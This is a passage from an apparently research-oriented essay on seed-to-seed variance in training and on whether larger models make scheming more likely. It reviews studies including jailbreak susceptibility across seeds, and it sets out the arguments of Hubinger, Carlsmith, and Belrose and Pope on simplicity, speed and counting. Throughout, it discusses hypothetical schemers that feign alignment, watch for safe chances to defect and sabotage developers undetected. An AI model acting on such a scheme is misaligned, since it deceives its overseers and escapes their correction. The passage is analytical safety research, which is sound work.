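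1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
2. From step 16 to step 256, the models learn how common each token is, and their predictions converge sharply.
3. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start to use the context, each in its own way, and their predictions diverge sharply.
4. After that, their predictions slowly converge again. This phase begins at about the time that induction heads form, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

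Prediction error fell throughout, even in the third phase, so the models were getting closer to the real distribution of text while diverging from each other.

Size mattered most in the last phase. Runs of the larger models converged faster, while runs of the smallest hardly converged and finished about as far apart as they had started. The later phases looked similar in a set of BERT models, and the Pythia models showed roughly the same pattern on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

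Convergence was also uneven across words. Models from different seeds came to agree on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The remaining disagreement was greatest where the training text gave the least guidance. On rare tokens, the models' predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the beginning, though untrained models agree only in the sense that none of them has learned anything.

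Two models that predicted text perfectly would make identical predictions. Larger models come closer to perfect prediction, so we should expect their predictions on ordinary text to converge somewhat. They may still disagree on inputs that such text doesn't cover.

### Average scores

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the 50 models at each size had a standard deviation of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, although a new fine-tuning seed changed 7% to 9% of the answers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) explains how accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. Across 60,000 training runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected if each picture had its own fixed chance of an error and errors on different pictures were independent.

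Jordan also split the test set in half. The network that scored highest on the first half was no better than average on the second, so its lead was luck. Although the runs made different mistakes, he estimates that their scores on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

Accuracy varies more from run to run when the test pictures differ in kind from the training pictures. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 points on sketches.

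In one comparison, the larger model varied more from run to run. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the sentence-pair test MRPC. The estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 for BERT-Large, which is about 100 times as much variance. Jordan treats this as a case of unstable training and cites earlier work suggesting that raising the learning rate gradually at the start, and training for longer in smaller steps, can reduce the problem. The extra variance may therefore come from a training recipe that suits BERT-Large badly rather than from the model's size itself.

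Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained networks of four sizes to generate pictures of ImageNet's classes, with 20 to 25 seeds per size. They scored the networks by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of the generated pictures are from those of real ones. The standard deviation between runs, as a percentage of the average score, was 0.74%, 1.24%, 1.72% and 1.42% from the smallest network to the largest.

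With so few runs, each of those figures could easily be off by about 15% of its value. The difference between the two largest networks may be chance, but the smallest network's lower spread is probably real. Making the network larger did not reduce the relative spread. Dufour and colleagues think this is because their training method adds fresh random noise at every step, which neither a larger network nor longer training averages out.

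Chance also affected training speed more in the larger networks. At the largest size, the best run needed 1 million steps to reach the score that the worst run reached after 2 million. At the two smallest sizes, the best run needed only about a fifth fewer steps than the worst. All these results come from one type of image generator and one dataset, so they don't show whether the same happens in language models.

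### Why wide networks should fluctuate less

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger networks to vary less. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, compare the output of one trained network with the average output over many seeds. For a network with N parameters, they predict that the typical difference shrinks slowly:

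typical difference ∝ N^(−1/4)

The argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel sums contributions from all the neurons, and these are random at the start of training. With h neurons per layer, the random parts largely cancel, leaving a relative fluctuation of about 1/√h. If the number of layers is fixed, the parameter count N grows as h², so the fluctuation shrinks as N^(−1/4). A network needs 16 times as many parameters to halve the fluctuation, and 10,000 times as many to cut it to a tenth.

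Small networks trained on handwritten digits followed this rule. When Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of 20 networks, test error stayed nearly flat as the networks grew beyond the interpolation threshold. Nearly all the benefit of further size in that experiment therefore came from smaller fluctuations from run to run.

The rule concerns an average over the data, and rare inputs hardly affect an average. Suppose that outputs fluctuate by 0.1 on ordinary inputs but by 1 on one input in 10,000. The root-mean-square fluctuation is √(0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 1), or 0.1005, which is barely more than the 0.1 on ordinary inputs. If larger networks fluctuated less than smaller ones on ordinary inputs but just as much on rare ones, the measured value would still fall with size.

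Geiger and colleagues also identify a source of randomness that network size doesn't reduce. An untrained network computes a random function, and the variation in that function stays about the same however wide the network is. Training removes this variation at the training points but leaves some elsewhere. In their experiments, the dataset was large enough to make the remaining variation negligible on test pictures. It could be much larger on an input unlike anything in the training data, as in the three-weight regression that started at (10, −10, 1).

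The theory also describes small fluctuations around one average function, in networks so wide that the kernel barely changes during training. It doesn't cover cases where training can settle on either of two rules, as with the BERT models, some of which relied on word overlap while others didn't.

### Which requests a model refuses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much safety-trained models vary on prompts meant to get past their training. They started with 75 language models of 1 billion parameters each, trained from three seeds on each of 25 sets of pretraining data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

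Each model answered each of 3,212 such prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, then calculated the correlation between two models' rates. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even identical models' rates would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected the correlations for this noise.

Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 when the data also differed. The pretraining seed therefore influenced which prompts a model refused much more than the choice among these 25 datasets did.

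Training runs can differ even when they use the same seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, where small differences in how processors carry out arithmetic build up over a long run. After safety training, the new models correlated with the original only slightly more than models from a different seed did. Dufour and colleagues repeated a run 24 times with its seed fixed and got almost identical scores, even though the final weights typically differed by 5% to 6%. The contrast between these results fits Jordan's account, in which an average score can stay the same while the individual answers behind it change.

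Chang and colleagues compared three model sizes, using 12 models per size and one of the 25 datasets. The gap in the last column is the increase in correlation from sharing a pretraining run.

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining seed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

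The largest models agreed a little more across seeds, but this is weak evidence of a trend. The 12 models at each size came from only three pretraining runs. At 1 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 0.145 to 0.209 across the 25 datasets, so a difference of 0.03 or 0.04 between sizes could easily depend on the choice of dataset.

In this experiment the pretraining seed mattered far more than the seed of the later training, whereas Zhong and colleagues found the opposite in BERT. This may be because the later seeds controlled different things. Fine-tuning BERT for a test like MultiNLI adds a classifier with random starting weights, and McCoy and colleagues' models differed partly in those weights. The safety training added no new parts, and its seed set only the order of the examples.

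### Runs that split into two groups

Zhao and colleagues use the split between successful and failed runs in their addition experiment to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The most common outcome jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually before and after that point. Someone who trained one model per size would probably see only the jump.

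When runs split into successes and failures, the effect of model size on the spread between runs depends on which sizes are tested. Suppose a share s of runs succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The variance between runs is then s × (1 − s), which is 0.09 when 10% of runs succeed, 0.25 when half do, and 0.09 again when 90% do. As growth makes success more likely, the variance rises until half of the runs succeed and then falls. Two experimenters who tested different ranges of sizes could therefore report opposite trends for the same ability.

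Zhao and colleagues saw the later part of this pattern in pretrained language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random values, using 80 seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When 10% of the data were questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the right format and the other scoring 25%, the level of guessing, or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around or above 25%. Since most of each model's starting weights were the same in every run, these results don't show how much models would vary if pretraining were repeated in full.

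In their grammar experiment, which used the two-rule task from Qin and colleagues' study, behavior instead varied more from run to run as models grew. With three layers, the 80 models' scores on the out-of-distribution questions clustered around 70%, and few models followed either rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each of these larger models tended to apply one rule consistently, but not all of them applied the same rule.

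This is the case most like scheming, because both rules score perfectly in training and differ only outside training. With enough capacity, a model could learn either rule fully, but the seed and the data determined which one it learned. However, the experiment used tiny models and an artificial language, and covered only a few model sizes.

Someone who monitored only the overall error would miss the split. In the experiment with Qwen models, the error in predicting ordinary training text formed a single smooth peak across seeds, while the error on MMLU questions formed separate clusters. The clusters also show that the split was not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

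Small numbers of seeds can miss a split too. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects are the same. Four of the five runs of their best model scored nearly 100% on unfamiliar kinds of objects, and the fifth did much worse. If only 5% of runs behave differently from the rest, the chance of seeing none of them is 86% with three seeds, 77% with five, and still about 8% with 50.

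### How large are the models?

The largest language models that these studies fully pretrained more than once are Chang and colleagues', which have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues went up to 410 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found variation on out-of-distribution tests at larger scales, so 1 billion parameters may not be the largest size at which pretraining has been repeated.

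Either way, it is far below frontier scale. The developers of the strongest models generally don't publish their sizes, but the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. By that measure, even Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion training tokens, took about 1,200 times as much computation as one of Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs. Repeating a frontier run to measure the effect of the seed would double its cost, and one repeat would reveal very little about rare outcomes.

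Developers can repeat the later stages of training much more cheaply than pretraining. But those repeats all start from one pretrained model, and in Chang and colleagues' experiment, models that shared a pretraining run were almost interchangeable. The safety training in that experiment also left out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a schemer would earn reward, so the experiment did not measure how reinforcement learning affects variation between runs.

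## How much of a large model's capacity would a scheming goal cost?

Repeated training runs reveal little about outcomes that are rare or hidden, so much of the debate about scheming concerns which models we should expect SGD to produce. One argument is that schemers can have simpler goals than other models, so a training process biased toward simplicity should be more likely to produce them. The strength of this argument could depend on the model's size, because a goal may take up only a tiny part of a large model's capacity.

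### Why a schemer's goal could be simpler

Evan Hubinger made the simplicity argument in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He divided a model into knowledge about the world, a procedure for working out how to reach a goal, and the goal itself. All models that do well on hard tasks need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so differences in their complexity come mainly from their goals.

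Suppose developers want a model to act on human values, and a precise description of those values is long. A model that has those values must contain the whole description. A model that aims to find out and do what its developers want needs a shorter description, but it still has to identify the right people or instructions to follow. A schemer needs only some long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and can use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want. Making the developers' objective more complicated lengthens the descriptions of the first two goals but not the schemer's, so Hubinger expects the schemer to have the simplest goal once the objective is complicated enough.

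Carlsmith replies that the objective may not be complicated, since developers might just reward a model for collecting gold coins. He also doubts the argument's prediction about schemers. If training selects strongly for simplicity, a model trained on gold coins could end up with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. One could answer that things that did come up are simpler for a model to pursue, but that would also favor gold coins and reward.

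In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope question the division into parts. They argue that planning machinery general enough to serve any goal takes a lot of capacity, because it can't specialize in the task at hand. They also construct a parallel argument that a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting, since an overfitted network could output a constant on everything outside its training set. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function doesn't seem simple.

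### Two measures of simplicity

Hubinger measures a network's simplicity by imagining its algorithm rewritten as a computer program, where a shorter program means a simpler network. Carlsmith calls this "rewriting simplicity." The measure depends on the programming language, but theorists often ignore this because changing languages adds at most a constant to the length. Carlsmith is unsure that the constant is negligible here, and it could easily exceed a difference of a few dozen bits.

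Carlsmith usually prefers parameter simplicity, which is roughly how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Training has a limited number of parameters to work with, so this measure is more clearly connected to what SGD does.

He warns against a third usage, in which "simple" just means "likely". Belrose and Pope similarly argue that if a language gives short descriptions to likely models, calling schemers simple in that language assumes they are likely.

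### From a million parameters to 50

Carlsmith estimates how much a simpler goal could save in a model with a trillion parameters. He supposes that the model uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 of them:

parameters per concept ≤ (1% × 1 trillion) / 10,000 = 1 million

Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving honesty out would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

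A schemer still has to represent honesty, however, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to earn reward. The comparison therefore depends on how much capacity it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Hubinger describes this as adding a pointer to the concept the model should pursue. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why pointing to a complicated concept should take more capacity than pointing to a simple one. It could if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, because more complicated concepts would then have longer numbers, such as "125,355" rather than "15". Schemers would have an advantage in that case, because many more of the listed concepts could serve as their goals.

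To estimate that advantage, Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, a generous figure that allows over a thousand concepts per parameter. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own address, so with an efficient code the average pointer takes at most 50 bits. If a non-schemer's goal has an average pointer and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, 50 bits would take only about 14 parameters.

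Both estimates are rough, and a goal with an unusually long pointer would cost more. But neither number has to grow in proportion to the model. A larger model may represent honesty in more detail, but it could still manage with a million parameters if a smaller one did. Knowing a thousand times as many concepts would add only about 10 bits to a pointer. If both numbers stay fixed, they take up these shares of models of different sizes:

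| Parameters in the model | Share taken by 1 million | Share taken by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

### Freed parameters or a preference for simplicity

Whether these shrinking fractions matter depends on why training would favor simplicity. In Carlsmith's account, a simpler goal might free parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, or SGD might be biased toward simple models even when they earn no more reward.

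Suppose only freed parameters matter, and a model's error is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is its number of parameters. Freeing k parameters then lowers the error by a fraction of about 0.1 × k/N. In a trillion-parameter model, freeing a million parameters would lower the error by one part in 10 million, and freeing 50 would lower it by one part in 200 billion. Each of these gains would be ten times smaller in a model ten times as large. Carlsmith thinks differences this small could easily be lost among other influences, such as when developers stop training.

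Scale would therefore weaken the simplicity argument for expecting schemers. It would equally weaken any penalty for extra machinery, such as a routine that checks whether it is safe to defect. A million-parameter routine takes up a ten-thousandth of a model with 10 billion parameters but only a hundred-millionth of one with 100 trillion. This fits Hubinger's suggestion that small models lose deceptive reasoning because they lack room for it. Growth would remove one obstacle to schemers, but it would not make training favor them.

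The result is very different if SGD prefers simplicity for its own sake. Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a model's probability:

odds in favor of the simpler model = 2^(difference in bits)

A 50-bit advantage then multiplies the odds by about 10^15, whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. Marty and colleagues propose a trade-off in which a rule's length also counts in absolute bits, so the shorter of two rules that fit equally well has the advantage in a network of any size.

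Hubinger thinks of alignment as some number of bits "underwater". If training favors schemers by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1, he thinks a modest intervention might be enough to reverse it. If training favors them by 10,000 bits, reversing it might require fundamentally different training methods. He does not know which is closer to the truth.

On this view, the extra machinery also counts in full. If a schemer saves 50 bits on its goal but needs 200 bits for its checking routine, its description is 150 bits longer at every model size. Carlsmith thinks a schemer's additional reasoning might need parameters of its own. Hubinger argues that it needs only more computation, because a schemer can use the planning ability that every capable model has to work out what to do. Whether a preference for simplicity favors schemers depends on who is right, and model size doesn't settle that.

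Some evidence suggests that networks favor simple solutions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes how common architectures and random starting values make simple functions much more likely than complex ones, even before training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice in training, amounts to a strong preference for short programs. However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which small networks learned simple logical functions, and expresses doubt that the preference observed there is a proxy for a universal preference for short programs.

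A preference for simple functions may also fail to extend to goals. The preference helps a network make predictions because real-world patterns tend to be simple, but, as Carlsmith notes, there is generally no true goal for a model to discover. A very strong preference for simplicity could even discourage scheming. If SGD keeps simplifying a model's goal no matter how well the model performs, earning reward won't protect that goal, and the model has less reason to scheme.

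### The cost of extra reasoning

Scheming also takes computation. A schemer has to decide to seek reward and watch for a chance to defect. Carlsmith points out that some schemers would also have to sabotage their developers' work without getting caught. A schemer can avoid the extra computation for sabotage by behaving like a reward-seeker until it has a chance to defect.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation a model would use to decide to seek reward, assuming a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes ten steps, and the model can't begin its task until it has finished them, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. That percentage is a thousand times the 0.0001% of parameters that a simpler goal might save under his million-parameter estimate. No one knows how much either percentage would affect reward,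 but Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters.

The calculation leaves out several ways to make scheming less demanding. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of working it out every time, which would replace some of the computation with storage. People who worry most about scheming tend to expect all this reasoning to be easy for a sophisticated model. Carlsmith agrees that deciding to scheme may be easy, but he expects it to be harder to recognize a safe opportunity when developers monitor the model closely and set traps.

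If extra reasoning matters only because it lowers reward, growth should weaken this penalty too, though perhaps more slowly. A network's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width, so if depth and width grow at the same rate, a network with ten times as many parameters is only about 2.2 times as deep. The share of the sequence taken up by ten steps would then fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%, while the share of the model taken up by a million parameters would fall from 0.0001% to 0.00001%. If the number of extra steps stays the same, the penalty for slow reasoning would therefore increase relative to the benefit of a simple goal. More capable models might need fewer extra steps, while closer monitoring might force them to take more.

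If training prefers fast computation for its own sake, ten extra steps could count equally against a model of any size. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues for adding such a preference, known as a speed prior, to make deceptive programs less likely. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out a possible flaw in this approach. The model might solve problems by running a fast search of its own, and a fast search tends to find simple algorithms, so the preference for simplicity could return inside the model.

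Hubinger expects scale to weaken the preference for speed. In his view, a network's size mostly limits how much it can compute, rather than penalizing each step. A larger network can run simple algorithms that take longer, so training can put more weight on simplicity, which he thinks favors schemers. His evidence is that in double descent, test error peaks at the smallest networks able to fit their training data. Carlsmith reports AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection that current language models don't fit their training data.

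Belrose and Pope think SGD is instead biased against scheming. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with a schemer's chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it can safely defect. The first point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain over many tokens. As for the second, planted backdoors show that networks can learn sharp changes in behavior, but only after training on examples that call for them.

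### Simplicity, speed and counting together

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris consider simplicity, speed and counting together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). In their model, a motivation gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. Reward-seekers and schemers can both do very well by this standard. So can a "kludge", their term for a collection of narrow motivations that each work in particular situations. Selection on behavior doesn't fully determine which of the three training produces, so the outcome also depends on "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others.

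| Prior | What it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Reward-seekers and schemers over kludges | One general motivation may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
| Counting | Schemers over reward-seekers | Many long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Speed | Reward-seekers over schemers, and perhaps kludges over both | Pursuing reward directly takes less reasoning, and narrow habits take less still |

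In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, simplicity favors reward-seekers as well as schemers, so it plays a different role than in Hubinger's argument. They don't assign numerical weights to the priors. They also list other priors, including habits from pretraining and the possibility that a schemer turns into a reward-seeker because it never uses its other motives during training.

Mallen and Shlegeris note that larger language models learn more general patterns, which suggests that kludges might become less likely with scale. But one commenter cites evidence that larger models also memorize a greater share of their pretraining documents. Another commenter asks whether speed is a prior, since slow reasoning seems to matter only if it lowers reward. The reply is that some speed pressure works through reward, but a network's depth also limits how many sequential steps it can take, and SGD might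 favor shorter computations for other reasons.

A third commenter objects that counting arguments are invalid unless they account for the neural network's prior, meaning how likely each possible model is before training selects among them. If each of a million schemers has a probability of one in a billion, their combined probability is 0.1%, so a single reward-seeker with a probability of 1% is ten times as likely as all of them together. On this view, simplicity and speed help determine each model's probability, and counting only adds those probabilities up. Treating counting as a separate consideration also risks using the same fact twice, because the simplicity argument already relies on the large number of goals that lead to scheming.

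## Does a larger solution set change the share of schemers in it?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope tried the counting argument on a question with a known answer, which is whether neural networks overfit. Their parody goes as follows:

1. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new data.
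3. In that sense, more networks overfit than generalize.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign a sum to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training problems right. The share of those that also get more than half of the test problems right was too small for their high-precision software to handle. If training picked at random from the functions that fit the training problems, the network would practically never learn to add, but such networks do generalize.

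According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually do better on new data, and never do worse if developers adjust the starting values and learning rate to the width. This conflicts with another implication of the parody, that larger networks should overfit more because they can compute more functions and most of the extra ones do badly on new data.

Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues "poisoned" some networks by rewarding them during training for failing on a second set of examples. The poisoned networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5% on the same problem, even though bad solutions lay close to its path.

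Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favor one. They reject the principle altogether, so they think counting goals is no better than counting functions.

A commenter on the essay gave an example involving goals, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted the new episodes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, whatever its real goal, so moving the coin could not rule out any of those goals. He added that scheming is far beyond the abilities of an AI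 that plays such a simple game.

### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that the parody fails because it counts functions instead of programs. He gave the example of a learner that sees some points on a straight line. Only one function is the line, while a great many memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. But many different programs compute the line, including short ones padded with bits that do nothing. Programs for the line outnumber those that memorize the points, because a short program leaves more bits free to vary.

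Another commenter imagined a network with one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. If memorizing the training data takes up half the memory, the other 4 million bits can hold anything, so 2^4,000,000 versions of the network memorize the data. If a simple algorithm does the same job in one kilobyte, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 versions use the algorithm, which is 2^3,992,000 times as many.

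The commenter pointed out that the free memory could hold anything that has no effect in training, even if it has an effect elsewhere. A program that follows the algorithm in training and does something else afterward also fits the data, but it needs extra bits to detect when it is in training.

Belrose answered that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of varying length. She said the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers is a substantive empirical one and could easily be false. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings, but that we don't understand them well enough to do so. Belrose would weight the settings by the distribution that a network's random starting values are drawn from, and she doesn't consider that a counting argument.

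*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the choice of what to count to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one picks it:

- Picking two random points on the circle gives 1/3.
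- Picking a random point on a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2.
- Picking a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

Whether the share of schemers changes depends on what we treat as equally likely, such as functions or parameter settings. For a trained network, the training process determines how likely each solution is. SGD moves through parameter settings, so counting those is more natural than counting functions, but SGD might still favor some settings over others.

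### Why size cancels out

A simple model shows what happens to the count as a network grows. It is an idealization: the network is a string of N bits, and training is equally likely to end at any string that performs well. Suppose a solution needs particular values for a of the bits and works whatever the other bits are. Then:

number of settings that contain the solution = 2^(N − a)

A second solution that fixes b bits has 2^(N − b) settings, so the ratio between them is:

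2^(N − a) / 2^(N − b) = 2^(b − a)

The network size, N, cancels out. The table compares a 1,000-bit solution with a 1,010-bit one in both a small network and a large one.

| Bits in the network | Settings with the 1,000-bit solution | Settings with the 1,010-bit solution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2^1,000, or about 10^301 | 2^990, or about 10^298 | 1,024 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^999,000, or about 10^300,729 | 2^998,990, or about 10^300,726 | 1,024 |

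The solution set is 2^998,000 times as large in the second network, but the shorter solution still makes up 99.9% of it. At both sizes, schemers make up about 0.1% of the set if only the longer solution is a schemer, and 99.9% if only the shorter one is.

A larger network could also implement a solution in more places, but as with reordered neurons, this multiplies both counts by about the same factor.

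A commenter on the 2026 post defended counting arguments by imagining a transformer with a quadrillion layers and every possible assignment of values to its weights. Some of these assignments would produce a superintelligent AI, and the commenter expects only a tiny fraction of those to be friendly. That may be true, but in the idealized count, adding layers doesn't change the fraction once a network is large enough to represent both friendly and unfriendly AIs.

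The post's author replied with a comparison to biology. Among DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the author expects hardly any to produce legs. Yet evolution produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs, so a selection process can easily favor a trait that is rare among the possibilities.

### Many possible goals

The counting argument for scheming relies on schemers having many possible goals. Suppose schemers and non-schemers share m bits of knowledge and planning ability. A non-schemer needs p more bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer needs r bits for the extra machinery of scheming, such as checking whether it is safe to defect, and g bits to name one of K possible goals. This gives:

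non-schemer settings = 2^(N − m − p)

schemer settings = K × 2^(N − m − r − g)

schemers per non-schemer = 2^(p − r) × K / 2^g

If naming one of K goals takes log₂ K bits, then 2^g equals K and the last part of the formula is 1. For example, naming one of 1,024 goals takes 10 bits. Those 10 bits make each schemer 1,024 times rarer, but there are 1,024 such schemers, one for each goal, so the two effects cancel.

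Byrnes makes much the same point in words. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops after "is" might use whatever random bits come next as its goal. Counting all the possible endings and noting that the unfinished sentence is shorter are two ways of describing the same advantage.

Only the difference between p and r remains. If specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits and building the machinery of scheming takes 40, there are 1,024 schemers for every non-schemer. If the machinery takes 60 bits, the ratio is reversed. Neither ratio depends on the size of the network.

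The share of schemers rises if naming a goal takes fewer than log₂ K bits. With K = 1,024 goals, if each took only seven bits to name, there would be eight times as many schemers. But seven bits in one place can distinguish only 128 goals, so different schemers would have to store their goals in different places or forms.

The formula also assumes that a model's goal is a separate part that one could swap for another. Belrose and Pope call a similar assumption "goal realism" and reject it. They think an AI learns many situation-specific habits, and that people use the word "goal" to summarize the resulting behavior. If they are right, there may be no separate part of the model where random bits could specify a goal.

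### When size does matter

In this model, growth can make scheming possible, because a network too small to hold a schemer can't be one. For example, a network of 1,005 bits has room for the 1,000-bit solution but not for the 1,010-bit one. If the longer solution is the schemer, the share of schemers is zero until the network reaches 1,010 bits, then jumps to 1 in 1,025 and stays there as the network grows further.

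Larger models may also represent more concepts that could serve as goals. Suppose a model represents a thousand times as many concepts and so needs about 10 more bits to name any one of them. The larger choice of goals offsets the longer names for schemers, but not for non-schemers, which still have only one acceptable goal. The ratio of schemers to non-schemers therefore rises by a factor of about a thousand.

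The effect disappears if the intended goal keeps a short name, perhaps because it comes up constantly in training. The effect also depends on how many concepts the model has learned, which doesn't have to grow in proportion to its number of parameters.

Spare capacity could also contain a dormant routine by accident. Suppose the routine consists of c bits in a row, each of which must have a particular value. If the network's spare bits are random, the chance of finding the routine at any given place is 1 in 2^c, and N spare bits contain about N places to look:

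expected number of accidental copies ≈ N / 2^c

A 100-bit routine would be expected to appear by chance about 8 × 10^−21 times in 10 billion spare bits, and about 8 × 10^−18 times in a thousand times as many. Making the network a thousand times larger therefore raises the expected number about as much as shortening the routine by 10 bits. A 30-bit routine would appear about nine times in the smaller network, but 30 bits aren't quite enough to store four letters of ordinary text.

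An accidental copy of the routine would do nothing unless the rest of the network fed it input and used its output. If connecting the copy requires specifying its location, picking out one of N places takes about log₂ N bits. Those extra bits cancel the benefit of having more places where a copy could arise.

A spare bit has no effect until something reads it, but a new neuron changes the network's output unless its weights are very small or its effects cancel out. So any solution in a larger network must also keep the extra neurons from interfering. If this is equally hard for schemers and non-schemers, their ratio stays the same, but if one kind of solution tolerates interference better, its share should rise with size. This might be why, as Wilson suggests, simple solutions take up more of the volume in larger networks, but we still wouldn't know whether the simple solutions are schemers.

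### Learning coefficients

Parameters can take a nearly continuous range of values, so researchers usually measure the volume of a region of parameter space instead of counting settings. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how these volumes behave. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, summarize its main result. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution in which the error is at most c higher than at the solution itself. When c is small:

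V(c) is proportional to c^λ

The exponent λ is the solution's learning coefficient. A solution with a smaller λ keeps more of its volume as the tolerance c gets stricter.

Suppose a network has one parameter, x, and the best value is 0. If the error is x², it stays below c when x is between −√c and √c, so λ is 1/2. If the error is x⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. The table shows the width of each range.

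| Tolerance c | Width if the error is x² | Width if the error is x⁴ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1/100,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

Adding a second parameter that has no effect multiplies both volumes by the same factor, so the learning coefficients and the ratio don't change. Spare bits likewise didn't change the ratio in the idealized network.

The tolerance depends on the amount of training data. With n examples, Bayesian inference gives most weight to settings whose average error is within roughly 1/n of the best. For two regions that fit the data equally well, this gives, apart from a constant factor:

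weight of region 1 / weight of region 2 ≈ n^(λ₂ − λ₁)

This is the trade-off that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply to alignment, in the case where both solutions fit equally well. With learning coefficients of 50 and 52 and a million examples, the region around the first solution has 10^12 times the weight of the region around the second.

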